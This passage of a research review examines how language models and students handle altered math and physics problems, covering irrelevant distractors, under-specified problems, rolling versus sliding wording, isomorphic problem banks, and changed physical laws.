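In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The question asks what he should pay now, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered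 $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by treating any "discount" as a multiplication. They hypothesize that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data, where nearly every number in a problem is needed to solve it. They conclude that the models' reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. This report calls this solution-pattern retrieval, in which the model, for example, recognizes a subtraction problem and subtracts.

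Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models by putting eight solved examples before each NoOp question. In one experiment, the examples were versions of the same question without the distractor. In another, they were different NoOp questions whose solutions ignored the added clause. Llama-3-8B did no better with the NoOp examples and Phi-3 did slightly worse, although a person who had seen eight questions with irrelevant clauses would probably expect another. Some weaker models improved markedly when they saw solved versions of the same question, but Mirzadeh and colleagues don't explain why.

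### Paired problems in ProbleMathic

*Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines irrelevant information more carefully. Its dataset, ProbleMathic, pairs ordinary word problems with versions that contain extra numbers. An added quantity must not derive from the existing ones, share a unit with any of them, or give new numerical information about them. In one problem, Tim adds 14 rulers to a drawer that holds 11 rulers and 34 crayons, and the distractor is that the drawer goes from 80% to 95% full. Percentages can't be added to rulers, so anyone who checks units can discard them.

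For the test itself, the researchers wrote the altered problems by hand. Averaged over runs with no, one or two worked examples, the scores fell as follows:

| Model | Original problems | With distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.7% | 78.6% | 15.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.7% | 73.5% | 18.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% | 72.4% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 73.4% | 42.9% | 30.5 points |

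Anantheswaran and colleagues report an average loss of about 26% of the original score. However, some original problems probably had no altered version, even though the problems are described as pairs. Gemini's scores on the simpler problems fit a set of 80 originals but only 61 altered versions, so part of the drop may come from comparing different problems.

The handwritten problems also don't always follow the rules for the generated ones. In one, Victor uses 0.625 of a scoop of brown sugar and 0.25 of a scoop of white sugar for brownies. The distractor gives the amounts for cookies, 0.875 and 0.5. The question asks how much more brown sugar he used for brownies, presumably meaning more than white sugar, which gives 0.375. But the distractor makes the question ambiguous, because it could just as well mean more than for the cookies. That reading has a false premise, since the cookies took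 more brown sugar.

For the generated problems, two of the researchers graded a sample of 310. They found that 49% had a clean distractor and another 27% had one that was close to the problem's subject or used the same units but did not affect the solution. In 18%, the added number gave away a step of the calculation. In the remaining 6%, it made the official answer wrong. The graders agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a problem was acceptable. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

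κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Training small models on problems with distractors raised their scores on other such problems by about 8%. This suggests that distractors mislead models partly because they have learned to use every number given, and that training on problems with useless numbers makes them more likely to leave one out.

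### The 2026 replication

A 2026 replication tested that idea more directly by checking which added clauses a sensible reader would ignore. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic researchers worked, had released the templates but not the NoOp questions, so the replication needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, using the three published NoOp examples as a guide. Removing the malformed ones left 945. Benjamin Sturgeon published the replication's audited questions on Hugging Face.

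Two models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, then labeled each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 distractors (12% of the total) that GPT-5.5, which had not written them, labeled irrelevant.

One distractor that passed was a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. Another was that four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls. GPT-5.5 rejected a note that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been ruled two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That note plausibly changes the score, so a model that uses it is following the problem as written. GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before.

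The researchers tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On all 945 questions, the models' scores fell by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the audit, the drop was 0 to 2 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero for any of the three models.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative of the three. GPT-4o dates from the time of the original study, so two years of progress can't explain why its drop disappeared. The change was in the set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, still lost many points on the unaudited set. If the drop measured a weakness in reasoning that better models outgrow, Opus's drop should have been much smaller.

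The replication's explanation is that a solver may reasonably assume that a stated fact is meant to be used, so mentioning that five kiwis were small suggests that the small ones don't count. Schools teach this habit, since most textbook problems give exactly the numbers needed. On this view, the answer 185 comes from an assumption about what the questioner wants, and the model's arithmetic and logic are otherwise sound.

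The grading method may also have inflated the original drop. Both studies could take the last number in a response as the answer. A response of "190, or 185 if he throws away the small ones" would then be marked wrong, as would one that gave 190 and then remarked that the 5 small kiwis made no difference. Models are more likely to add such remarks when a problem contains a distractor, especially an ambiguous one.

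### How far the audit can be trusted

The explanation doesn't cover every published example. Liam's problem gives the supplies' current prices, and the question is what he should pay now. No sensible reading makes last year's prices the answer, so o1-preview got it wrong. The kiwi problem is less clear-cut, but the question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones count toward that total.

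The rejected remark about last month's sale price is much like Liam's inflation clause. Most readers would say an old price doesn't affect what something costs today, but the audit excluded the remark because a solver might wonder which price to use. If GPT-5.5 applied that standard throughout, it removed tempting but fair distractors along with the truly ambiguous ones, and the 117 that remained would be the easier ones. They are not all trivial, though, since a model has to compare the size of the order with the threshold to ignore the discount on 50 anchors.

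The two auditors also disagreed often. Claude Opus kept 36% of the distractors, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and their kappa was only 0.32. Kappa is low partly because GPT-5.5 was much stricter. If kappa measures agreement on keep-or-reject decisions, two auditors who keep 12% and 36% can't score above 0.40, even if the more lenient one keeps everything the stricter one does. A kappa of 0.32 would then mean that Opus also kept about 100 of the 117 distractors GPT-5.5 kept. If kappa covers all three labels, that conclusion doesn't follow.

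More importantly, the drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor selected the questions. Opus, the less strict auditor, kept roughly 340. If GPT-4o lost 32 points over all 945 questions, as in the original study, and nothing on those 340, it must have lost about 50 points on the other 605. The failures were therefore heavily concentrated in questions that Opus had marked as unclear, as the replication's explanation predicts.

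But a language model used as a judge may share the weakness being tested. If models tend to use every number they are given, an auditor with the same tendency will judge a useless number relevant, or at least ambiguous, and will hide the weakness by rejecting exactly the questions that other models fail. Human graders could settle whether this happened. The two people who checked ProbleMathic's generated problems found that only 6% of the distractors made the official answer wrong, while GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the replication's distractors. The distractors and criteria differed, but the gap is large enough to make a human audit of the replication's questions worthwhile.

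The audited sample is also too small to rule out a modest effect. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on 117 questions has a 95% interval of about 4 points on either side, and a wider one if several questions share a template. The sample rules out a 32-point drop for GPT-4o, but not a drop of three or four points.

Other recent results suggest that an effect of that size may exist. In *Seirênes* (2026), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained a small model to write misleading hints for mathematics problems, rewarding each hint by how far it lowered the solver's success rate on the same problem. The hints lowered the scores of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. They were designed to steer the solver towards a wrong method, so they resemble the false suggestions in Solovyova's benchmark more than a remark about small kiwis. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems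 in Bengali, adding two facts lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. That is a large drop for models released after GPT-4o, but it is again unclear whether a careful reader would have ignored the facts.

The type of added text also makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures* describes an MIT study of 13 models by Chatziveroglou and colleagues. Filling up to 90% of the input with unrelated material, such as encyclopedia entries or financial reports, cut the number of solved GSM8K problems by an average of 56%. Adding on-topic but unnecessary facts cut it by 7%. The reasoning model o1-preview was barely affected by either, although it had lost 15 points on NoOp. A model that copes well with long irrelevant documents can therefore still be misled by a single clause that seems relevant.

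On the evidence so far, the original NoOp result greatly overstated how badly GPT-4o handles irrelevant facts. Much of the model's 32-point drop probably came from added clauses that a reasonable solver might treat as relevant. A model can leave out a stray number by reproducing the standard method for a school problem, so the replication does not show that GPT-4o or its successors derive their answers from principles.

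### Designing a fair test for physics

In physics, unlike in word problems about kiwis, a test writer can often prove that an added fact is irrelevant. The writer models the whole situation and checks whether changing the added quantity changes the requested one. For example, if an object slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height h onto a rough floor, its speed at the bottom of the ramp is √(2gh) for any friction coefficient of the floor. The proof covers only one reading of the text, so people still have to check that there is no other. The best check is to give the variants to physicists who don't know which sentence was added, and to keep only the variants on which they agree.

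*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* avoids ambiguity in a different way. It mixes the text of two mathematics problems, for example by alternating their lines, and tells the model to solve only the first, so the second is clearly irrelevant. This would remove too much from a physics test, which is meant to measure whether the model can decide what matters.

A better control is to pair each problem that has a distractor with a similar problem in which the same fact matters. For example, the floor's friction coefficient is not needed to find a block's speed at the bottom of a ramp, but it is needed to find how far the block then slides. Likewise, the mass is needed only if there is air resistance. A model that uses every number would fail the problems where the fact is irrelevant, and a model that has learnt to ignore unusual facts would fail the ones where it matters. A model would have to tell the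 two cases apart to solve both, though for very common problems it might do so from memory.

The test should also run with and without a warning that the problem may contain unnecessary information. If the warning removes most of the drop in accuracy, the models had been following the convention that every fact in a problem has a use. If they still insert the floor's friction coefficient after the warning, that convention doesn't explain the error. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead, such as one giving the student's age, would show how much of any drop comes from extra text alone.

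Graders would have to read the whole response instead of taking its last number, and give credit for an answer that states a reasonable assumption. The test would also need more problems than the replication had left after its audit. For a model that solves 95% of the originals, measuring a drop to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 independent problems, each run once with the distractor and once without.

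## Changing the wording, the setting or the data given

Distractors add unnecessary facts, but problems outside textbooks usually give too few facts and rarely include a helpful label such as "frictionless ramp". The solver has to decide which objects are touching, which forces act, and for how long before calculating anything. Researchers test this ability by leaving out data, changing a few words or moving a problem to a new setting. Students also find such changes hard, so several of the studies compare models with people.

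### Leaving out data

In *Examining the potential and pitfalls of ChatGPT in science and engineering problem-solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 40 homework problems that Burkholder had written for an engineering physics course. They used the GPT-4 versions available between May and August 2023 and ran each problem once. All the problems describe real situations. Sixteen are well-specified, meaning the text gives every value needed to solve them, and 24 are under-specified. ChatGPT solved 10 of the well-specified problems (62.5%) and 2 of the under-specified ones (8.3%).

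It is tempting to conclude that missing data cost GPT-4 54 percentage points. But the two groups contain different problems, not two versions of the same ones, and the 2023 preprint by Wang, Burkholder and colleagues prints one of each kind. In the well-specified one, a winch pulls a 500 lb log up a 30° hill with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the solver has to find how strong the rope must be. This is an ordinary ramp exercise with a stock formula:

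T = W(sin θ + μ cos θ) = 500 × (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866) = 596 lb

In the under-specified one, a child pulls on the drawers of a dresser, and the solver has to find how strong a wall mount must be to keep the dresser from tipping over. The text gives no numbers. The solver must realize that the dresser would turn about its front bottom edge, and then balance the turning effects around that edge. If the child's weight C acts a distance x in front of the edge, the dresser has weight W and depth d, and the mount pulls with force F at height H, then

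FH + Wd/2 = Cx, so F = (Cx − Wd/2)/H

ChatGPT couldn't find the pivot. Stating the dresser's weight and size would not have shown where the pivot was, so missing data explains little of this failure.

Wang and colleagues sorted the 28 failures by their main cause. They report the split between the two groups only for calculation errors, but the rest can be inferred because a bad assumption about missing data can only occur in a problem that lacks data.

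| | Well-specified | Under-specified |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 16 | 24 |
| Solved | 10 | 2 |
| Failed through a calculation error | 4 | 2 |
| Failed through a wrong model of the situation | 2 | 12 |
| Failed through a bad assumption about missing data | 0 | 8 |

If we don't count calculation errors as failures, ChatGPT solves 14 of the 16 well-specified problems and 4 of the 24 under-specified ones, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. If we also don't count bad assumptions, it solves 12 of the 24, which is still a much lower rate. ChatGPT failed most often because it misunderstood the physical situation.

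The Millennium Tower problem shows what such a failure looks like. The San Francisco skyscraper weighs about 7 tons per square foot over a base of 20,000 square feet. It stands on a concrete slab 10 feet thick, and 950 concrete piles, each 14 inches square and 80 feet long, support the slab. The solver has to estimate the force that each pile needs from the surrounding sand. The only missing value is the density of concrete, which is about 0.075 tons per cubic foot:

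| Load on each pile | Tons |
|---|---|
| Building: 140,000 tons / 950 | 147 |
| Slab: 15,000 tons / 950 | 16 |
| The pile's own weight | 8 |
| Total | 171 |

ChatGPT left out the concrete slab and piles, so it never needed the density of concrete. The omission lowers the result by 14%. Stating the density would have hinted that the concrete's weight matters, so the missing value may have contributed to the error. Running the same problem with and without the density would show how much that hint helps, but Wang and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison for any of their problems.

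The clearest case of a bad assumption is about a coffee cup that a driver has left on the roof of a car moving at 10 mph (4.47 m/s). How slowly must the car brake for the cup to stay put? Friction can slow the cup at a rate of at most μg, so the shortest safe stopping time is

t = v/(μg)

Wang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as a realistic coefficient of friction (μ) for a cup on a metal roof, which leads to a time of 1.1 to 0.8 s. ChatGPT in effect used μ = 1 and got 0.5 s. Its answer included a warning that the real time could be much longer if the friction was weaker. A careful physicist would also give that warning, but would choose a more realistic μ.

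ChatGPT usually filled gaps in the 24 under-specified problems on its own, and pointed out missing information in its first reply to only two. One of these was about a floating duck. When told to make a reasonable assumption, ChatGPT gave the duck a density of 950 kg/m³, which would put 93% of it under salt water. Only 20% is actually submerged, so its density should be about 0.2 × 1,025 = 205 kg/m³. Wang and colleagues give 260, which doesn't match their own percentage. They class ChatGPT's value as a bad assumption about missing data, but a solver who knows how much of the duck is under water can calculate its density.

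One of ChatGPT's ten successes on well-specified problems is also suspicious. The task was to convert horsepower to kilowatts using data in the text. ChatGPT ignored those data, used the standard definition of horsepower (lifting 550 pounds one foot in one second), and got credit for the right answer. A test that marks only final answers can't detect that ChatGPT recalled a fact instead of using the data given.

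In a second round, Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to solve each problem "step-by-step". It solved three problems it had failed before and failed one it had solved. Since each version ran only once, chance could account for all four changes.

Higher scores for newer models don't show whether this weakness persists. The textbook exercises that Bralin and Rebello gave to o3-mini in 2025 generally include the necessary data, but the model gave mixed results on one that left a pressure unclear. In that exercise, a gas starts at 103.0 kPa above atmospheric pressure (its gauge pressure) and expands to "a pressure of 101.3 kPa". In four of five runs, o3-mini sensibly took the second value as the full pressure and got the textbook's answer of 5.6 kJ of work. In the fifth, it treated that value as another gauge pressure and got 1.8 J.

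Leaving an assumption unstated can lead a model to the wrong answer. West found that GPT-4 missed a Force Concept Inventory question by choosing the option that would be right if air resistance mattered. After he added "assume air resistance is negligible", it answered correctly every time he repeated the question. Its original answer was a fair description of a real falling object, but it did not follow the convention in physics classes of ignoring air resistance.

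### Rolling or sliding

A few words can also decide which energy equation applies, as with the sliding block and the rolling sphere on the 5 m ramp. The general formula for rolling from rest is

v = √(2gh/(1 + β)), where β = I/(mR²)

and β is 2/5 for a solid sphere and 2/3 for a thin hollow one.

In *Descending an inclined plane with a large language model*, Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn (2025) tested GPT-4 on one problem about an object released on an incline, varying the object, the verb and the description of the surface. They deliberately kept the text minimal so that a good answer would have to state several assumptions. *Going Down an Incline with ChatGPT* (2024), a student poster from the same project, reports 170 responses, five to each of 34 variations. Unlike SymPyBench's three wordings of each template, these variations can change the motion itself. The table combines keywords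 of this kind, assuming that each object starts from rest at a height of 5 m.

| Wording | What happens | Speed at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A block slides down a frictionless ramp | It slides | 9.90 m/s |
| A solid sphere rolls down a no-slip ramp | It rolls | 8.37 m/s |
| A basketball goes down a wooden ramp | It rolls, roughly like a thin hollow sphere | About 7.7 m/s |
| A solid sphere goes down a frictionless ramp | It slides, because nothing makes it turn | 9.90 m/s |
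| A solid sphere rolls down a frictionless ramp | The description contradicts itself | 9.90 m/s if "rolls" is a mistake, 8.37 m/s if "frictionless" is |

Widenhorn, Sissons and Dunlap (2024) found in *Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem* that GPT-4 assumed rolling much less often for everyday objects such as a basketball than for geometric ones such as a solid sphere. The mistake is surprising because basketballs roll, but it would make sense if the words "solid sphere" triggered a remembered method. Textbooks mostly use solid spheres in problems about moments of inertia and rolling, and basketballs as projectiles. Treating the basketball as a sliding block gives 9.90 m/s, which is 29% too fast.

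GPT-4 may also have treated the basketball as a point because textbooks so often simplify objects this way, and one could defend that if the answer stated it. But Dunlap and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally didn't state its assumptions, even when its answer was correct. For the wooden ramp, an expert would mention that there must be enough friction to prevent slipping. For a ball that rolls down a slope of angle θ, this requires

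μ ≥ (β/(1 + β)) tan θ

To roll without slipping down a 30° ramp, a solid sphere needs a coefficient of static friction of at least 0.16, and a thin hollow one needs at least 0.23. At 60° the minimums are 0.49 and 0.69, so a ball that rolls down a gentle slope may skid down a steep one. Whether the formula for the rolling speed applies therefore depends partly on the angle, even though the angle doesn't appear in the formula.

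When the cues conflicted, GPT-4 generally gave no sign of a problem. A student who reads about a sphere rolling down a frictionless ramp may also pick one cue and carry on, especially in an exam, where questions are supposed to make sense. Dunlap and colleagues think that better instructions could fix both this problem and the unstated assumptions. If so, the failure reflects GPT-4's default way of answering more than its ability to notice the conflict.

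Widenhorn and colleagues compared GPT-4's responses with the views of experts and twenty introductory students. Nearly half of the responses agreed with the experts overall. If agreement only required choosing correctly between rolling and sliding, guessing would have done about as well. If it also required recognizing impossible scenarios, as it presumably did for the experts, the result is somewhat better than it sounds. The students also disagreed with the experts, but in different cases. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that technical terms may affect the model and students differently, which is plausible because students know the word "ball" long before they learn the term "solid sphere".

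Wang and colleagues saw the same error in one of their homework problems. ChatGPT treated a marble rolling up a ramp as a block and left out its rotational energy. This makes the predicted height too low, because a rolling solid sphere climbs 40% higher than a sliding block with the same initial speed. In the step-by-step round it included the rotation, so GPT-4 could account for it but didn't always do so.

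### The same method in a new setting

Isomorphic problems test whether a solver can recognize the same physics in a different story. Physics teachers can draw each exam question from a large bank of these problems and let students practise on the whole bank beforehand, without knowing which version they will get. The exam is fair only if the versions are about equally hard.

To check this, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, built 29 banks with 666 problems on introductory mechanics. A language model wrote the problems in stages, running code to choose values and check answers, and physics teachers reviewed the results. In one bank, someone drags an object across a rough surface at constant speed with a force F at an angle θ above the horizontal. The upward part of the pull reduces the load on the ground, so

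F cos θ = μ(mg − F sin θ), which gives F = μmg/(cos θ + μ sin θ)

In one version, a traveler drags a backpack along a road, and the solver must find its mass (10.3 kg). In another, a dog pulls a sled along an icy path, and the solver must find the force (50.9 N). The friction coefficient on the ice is 0.59, several times the realistic value for a sled. A solver who drew on everyday knowledge would distrust the problem, but simply applying the formula would earn the mark.

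More than 220 students answered questions from 20 of the banks on three midterm exams. Liu and colleagues also gave 20 banks to 17 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Phi-4. The two groups had 13 banks in common. Differences in difficulty between versions were not statistically significant in 15 of the students' 20 banks and 14 of the models' 20.

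The test can miss sizable differences, because each version had only 5 to 20 student answers. With 12 answers per version and an average score of 71%, chance alone would make the versions' scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.71 × 0.29/12) = 0.13

or 13 percentage points. The actual standard deviation within a bank averaged 15 points. Most of the variation could therefore be chance, but a version that was really 10 points harder than the rest would be difficult to spot.

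The models' results are more informative in some banks, such as one of 12 problems on angular momentum. On average, 57% of the models solved each version, with a standard deviation of under 4 points across versions. If every model had had an independent 57% chance on every version, the standard deviation would have been about 12 points, so most models must have solved either nearly all the versions or nearly none. Success on these problems depended on whether a model could handle the underlying problem, and hardly at all on the story or the numbers. As with new numbers, this is evidence that the models weren't recalling answers, but not evidence that they were deriving them.

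Six of the 20 banks given to the models include problems with images, and the models received only the text. The effect was large in a bank on the flight time of projectiles, where the figure contains essential information. The models averaged 27% on this bank and the students 81%, but that gap is not evidence of how well the models do physics. Leaving out all six banks hardly changes the overall finding, since difficulty was uniform in 10 of the remaining 14.

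### The boat and the net

The more interesting results come from the banks where difficulty varied. One covers energy lost to friction or drag. In one of its problems, a 250 kg boat coasts toward a dock at 3.0 m/s. It travels 5.0 m through water that exerts a constant drag of 150 N, then runs into an elastic net and stretches it by 2.0 m before stopping. The solver has to find the net's spring constant k.

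The boat starts with ½ × 250 × 3.0² = 1,125 J of kinetic energy. Drag removes 150 × 5.0 = 750 J before the boat reaches the net. But the boat is still in the water while the net stretches, so drag removes another 150 × 2.0 = 300 J. The net absorbs the remaining 75 J:

½k × 2.0² = 75, so k = 37.5 N/m

Qwen3-32B, one of the largest models in the test, left out the drag during the last two metres. The net then has to absorb 375 J, and k comes out as 187.5 N/m, five times too large. In a common textbook exercise, a block crosses a rough patch and then hits a spring on a smooth floor, so no friction acts while the spring compresses. Applying that method to the boat gives the model's answer, although the model could have left out the drag for some other reason.

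In a related version, a verbal clue indicates the distance. A ball rolls into a 2.0 m patch of mud and, "nearing the middle", hits an elastic band, so it has travelled about 1 m through the mud. The model used the full 2.0 m. Its solution also didn't account for the band being inside the mud, which kept slowing the ball while the band stretched.

Students also did badly on both versions, and Liu and colleagues infer that models and students are confused by the same things. That may be right, but their student data include only whether each answer was correct. A student who got the boat problem wrong may have forgotten the drag or made an unrelated mistake.

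Two other versions on which the models did poorly had flawed wording. A stunt performer falls from a height of 15 m onto a mat that compresses by 1.5 m while pushing up with 5,000 N. The performer's mass is 46 kg if the 15 m is measured to the top of the uncompressed mat, which makes the total drop 16.5 m, but 51 kg if it is measured to the compressed surface. Students asked about this during the exam and the instructor clarified it for the whole class, but the models had no one to ask. Generated problems often have such flaws. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* reports that two physicists judged 11% of 247 generated questions to be unsolvable as written.

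Across the 13 shared banks, how hard a version was for models was only loosely related to how hard it was for students. The correlation ranged from −0.37 to 0.54 and was above 0.30 in five banks. Random variation in so few student answers would hide much of any real similarity. The students had also had one to three weeks to practise on the banks, so some had probably seen some versions before, and a low correlation could partly reflect which ones they had practised.

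### How students use a solved example

Research on how students handle such changes predates the research on language models. Classic studies summarized in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* (Singh, 2016) show that experts tend to group physics problems by principle, while beginners group them by visible features such as pulleys or ramps. Two problems that a professor recognizes as isomorphic can therefore look unrelated to a student.

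In Singh's own example, a spinning wheel drops onto a floor with no forward speed, skids, and finally rolls. Students had to say how a rougher floor would affect its final speed. Friction pushes the wheel forward while slowing its spin, and for a uniform disk of radius R with an initial spin ω₀, the final speed is always ω₀R/3. A rougher floor only gets it there sooner. Of the 67 students who worked on this problem alone, 43% answered that more friction means a lower speed because friction opposes motion. That rule works in most of the exercises they had done, but here friction increases the wheel's forward speed.

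Lin and Singh (2016), in *Using Isomorphic Problems to Learn Introductory Physics*, tested whether a worked example helps. They had 362 students solve a problem about a boy on a tire swing, and most of the students also got the full solution to an isomorphic problem about a girl on a rollercoaster. Both problems use conservation of energy to find the speed and Newton's second law to find a force. The difference is in the direction of the acceleration, which always points toward the center of the circle. The girl is at the top of a hump, so her acceleration points down. The boy is at the bottom of his swing, so his points up:

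Rollercoaster: N = mg − mv²/r
Swing: T = mg + mv²/r

Many students found the right principles and then copied the minus sign. For a 30 kg boy on a 15 m rope who drops 13 m, with g = 10 m/s², the right tension is 300 + 520 = 820 N. The copied formula gives 300 − 520 = −220 N, which is impossible because a rope can't push. Some students apparently noticed this and switched the signs to get 220 N instead of rechecking the physics. The final question was whether a rope rated for 2,500 N would hold. All three values lead to "yes", so a grader who checked only the conclusion would have missed the error.

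One group studied the rollercoaster solution, handed it back, and then tried to solve both problems. The table shows its average scores out of 10, along with those of a second group that tried the swing problem without an example.

| Course | Rollercoaster, after studying its solution | Swing, after studying the rollercoaster | Swing, without an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| With calculus | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
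| Without calculus | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

The example clearly helped the students without calculus, many of whom had not known where to start. The gain for students with calculus was too small to be statistically significant. In the terms used for models, the weakest third of the calculus students could repeat a solution but had trouble adapting it. They scored 7.9 on the problem they had just studied and 4.6 on the new one.

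Trying the swing problem first and seeing the rollercoaster solution afterwards worked best for the calculus students. The number with the correct formula rose from 13 to 26 of 34, but four still had a wrong sign. Even some physics graduate students made mistakes. Without an example, 21 of 26 got the formula right and four treated the boy as if he were hanging still.

Lin and Singh also interviewed four students. One had copied the minus sign because he assumed that the two situations were the same: "So I just used whatever I knew from here." His explanation describes solution-pattern retrieval well, but he knew enough to correct the mistake. When the researcher asked him where the sign came from, he soon realized that the boy was at the bottom of the circle.

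### Whether people match patterns too

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that failing when a problem changes doesn't show that a model doesn't reason, since students and even graduate students fail this way too, and the same inference would lead to the "dubious conclusion" that people don't really reason either. According to the paper, both people and language models usually think by matching a situation to familiar patterns.

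In one study, 142 people and 46 models were given short everyday scenarios, each with a blank and two possible completions. One reads, "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." Turning around doesn't move the painting, so it is still north of Ali. People got 58% of questions like this right, and 64% when the object was something distant, such as a city. Guessing would give 50%. Across all the scenarios, people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek R1 90%. The scenarios that were hard for people were also hard for many models. When another 70 participants retried questions they had missed, they tended to get them wrong again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors.

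Some of the most striking examples can be interpreted another way. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% gave that answer. Studdiford and Lupyan count "colder" as correct both times, because neither the coffee nor the stew is on the stove. But a pot of stew near a stove that was just turned on is probably about to go on it, and a stew from the fridge would warm up even on the table. Readers also tend to assume that the stove is mentioned for a reason, as they do with distractors in word problems. Answers that use this background knowledge are sensitive to content, but they may also reflect good reasoning about an under-specified situation.

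Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scenario (north or south) and others mainly to its content (a painting or a mountain). Switching off the content-sensitive heads of Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, made its answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same was true on average across the top 15 models they examined this way.

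This is good evidence about why these models resemble people, but weaker evidence about how a strong model solves a physics problem. Gemma-4-12B got only 61% of the scenarios right. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1, which scored highest, resembled people less, and Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine their internal workings. The scenarios also call for a quick choice between two words. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people manage formal tasks such as arithmetic with learned procedures and pen and paper. Students solve a ramp problem this way, and a reasoning model does roughly the same when it writes out its working.

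The graduate students who forgot the boy's acceleration can reason, so a single failure on an altered problem can't show that a solver is incapable of reasoning. But when a student copies the minus sign from the rollercoaster, physics teachers conclude that she didn't derive the answer, and they would be right to conclude the same about a model. Sensitivity to surface features is evidence that the solver didn't derive the answer to that problem, though it doesn't show whether the solver could have.

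The kind of error also matters. A person could easily forget the drag on the boat, because the text states the 5 m explicitly but leaves the last 2 m to be inferred. Treating a basketball on a ramp as a sliding block is harder to explain as a human mistake. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently identified the relevant physics concepts, where students often get stuck, but then went wrong in picturing the situation. A model and a student with the same score on a set of variants may therefore need different help.

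Lin and Singh's interviews suggest a way to find out what a solver could have done. When the researcher asked a student to explain his minus sign, without telling him it was wrong, the student found the mistake. One could ask a model just as neutrally where the boat is while the net stretches, or what makes the basketball turn. One would have to ask the same question after correct answers too, because otherwise a model that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would appear to have understood.

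## Changing the laws of physics

Newton's laws hold in every variant described so far, so a solver that had memorized enough methods could pass all of these tests. If a problem replaces one of those laws with a new one, the memorized methods that rely on it give the wrong answer, whatever the numbers are.

Suppose that a block takes 2.0 s to slide from rest down a frictionless ramp. How long would it take on a ramp with the same slope and twice the length? Under Newton's law, the block accelerates at g sin θ, so for a ramp of length L

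L = ½(g sin θ)t², which gives t = √(2L/(g sin θ))

Under Newton's second law, doubling L multiplies the time by √2, to 2.8 s. If force equals mass times velocity, the block moves at the constant speed of g sin θ found earlier. The time is then L/(g sin θ), so doubling L doubles it to 4.0 s. A model that is given the new law and still answers 2.8 s has used the memorized method.

An answer of 4.0 s can't come from the Newtonian method, but it doesn't prove that the model derived the answer from the changed law. The model could have assumed, as many people do, that twice the distance takes twice the time, which is true under this law.

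### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu and colleagues, who proposed comparing usual and altered rules, tried the comparison on 11 tasks in 2023. In one, a model had to judge whether a chess opening was legal with the knights and bishops swapped. In another, it had to work with an invented version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 consistently did much worse under the altered rules. It usually passed the easier questions that checked whether it understood the new rules, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the drop. It also mostly did better than chance, so some of its skill carried over.

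The models' accuracy depended a good deal on how familiar the altered rules were. All the models tested added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed but did not close the gap between base 10 and the less common bases. Yet models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the altered ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

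None of the 11 tasks is a physics calculation, and the results are old. GPT-5 scored high on MATHEMAGIC's altered arithmetic, which shows that later models can apply some unusual rules.

### Zhang's three worlds

Zhang applied the method to physics in June 2026, using three worlds. In the first, force equals mass times velocity. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy bodies fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second.

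The models never saw these laws. They had to find them from 10 to 12 everyday observations, such as a block that moves at full pace the instant someone pulls it and halts the instant they let go. Each trial had four stages:

1. **Induction:** the model writes rules that explain all the observations.
2. **Formulation:** it restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. **Prediction:** it applies them to five new situations.
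4. **Review:** it looks for mistakes in its earlier work.

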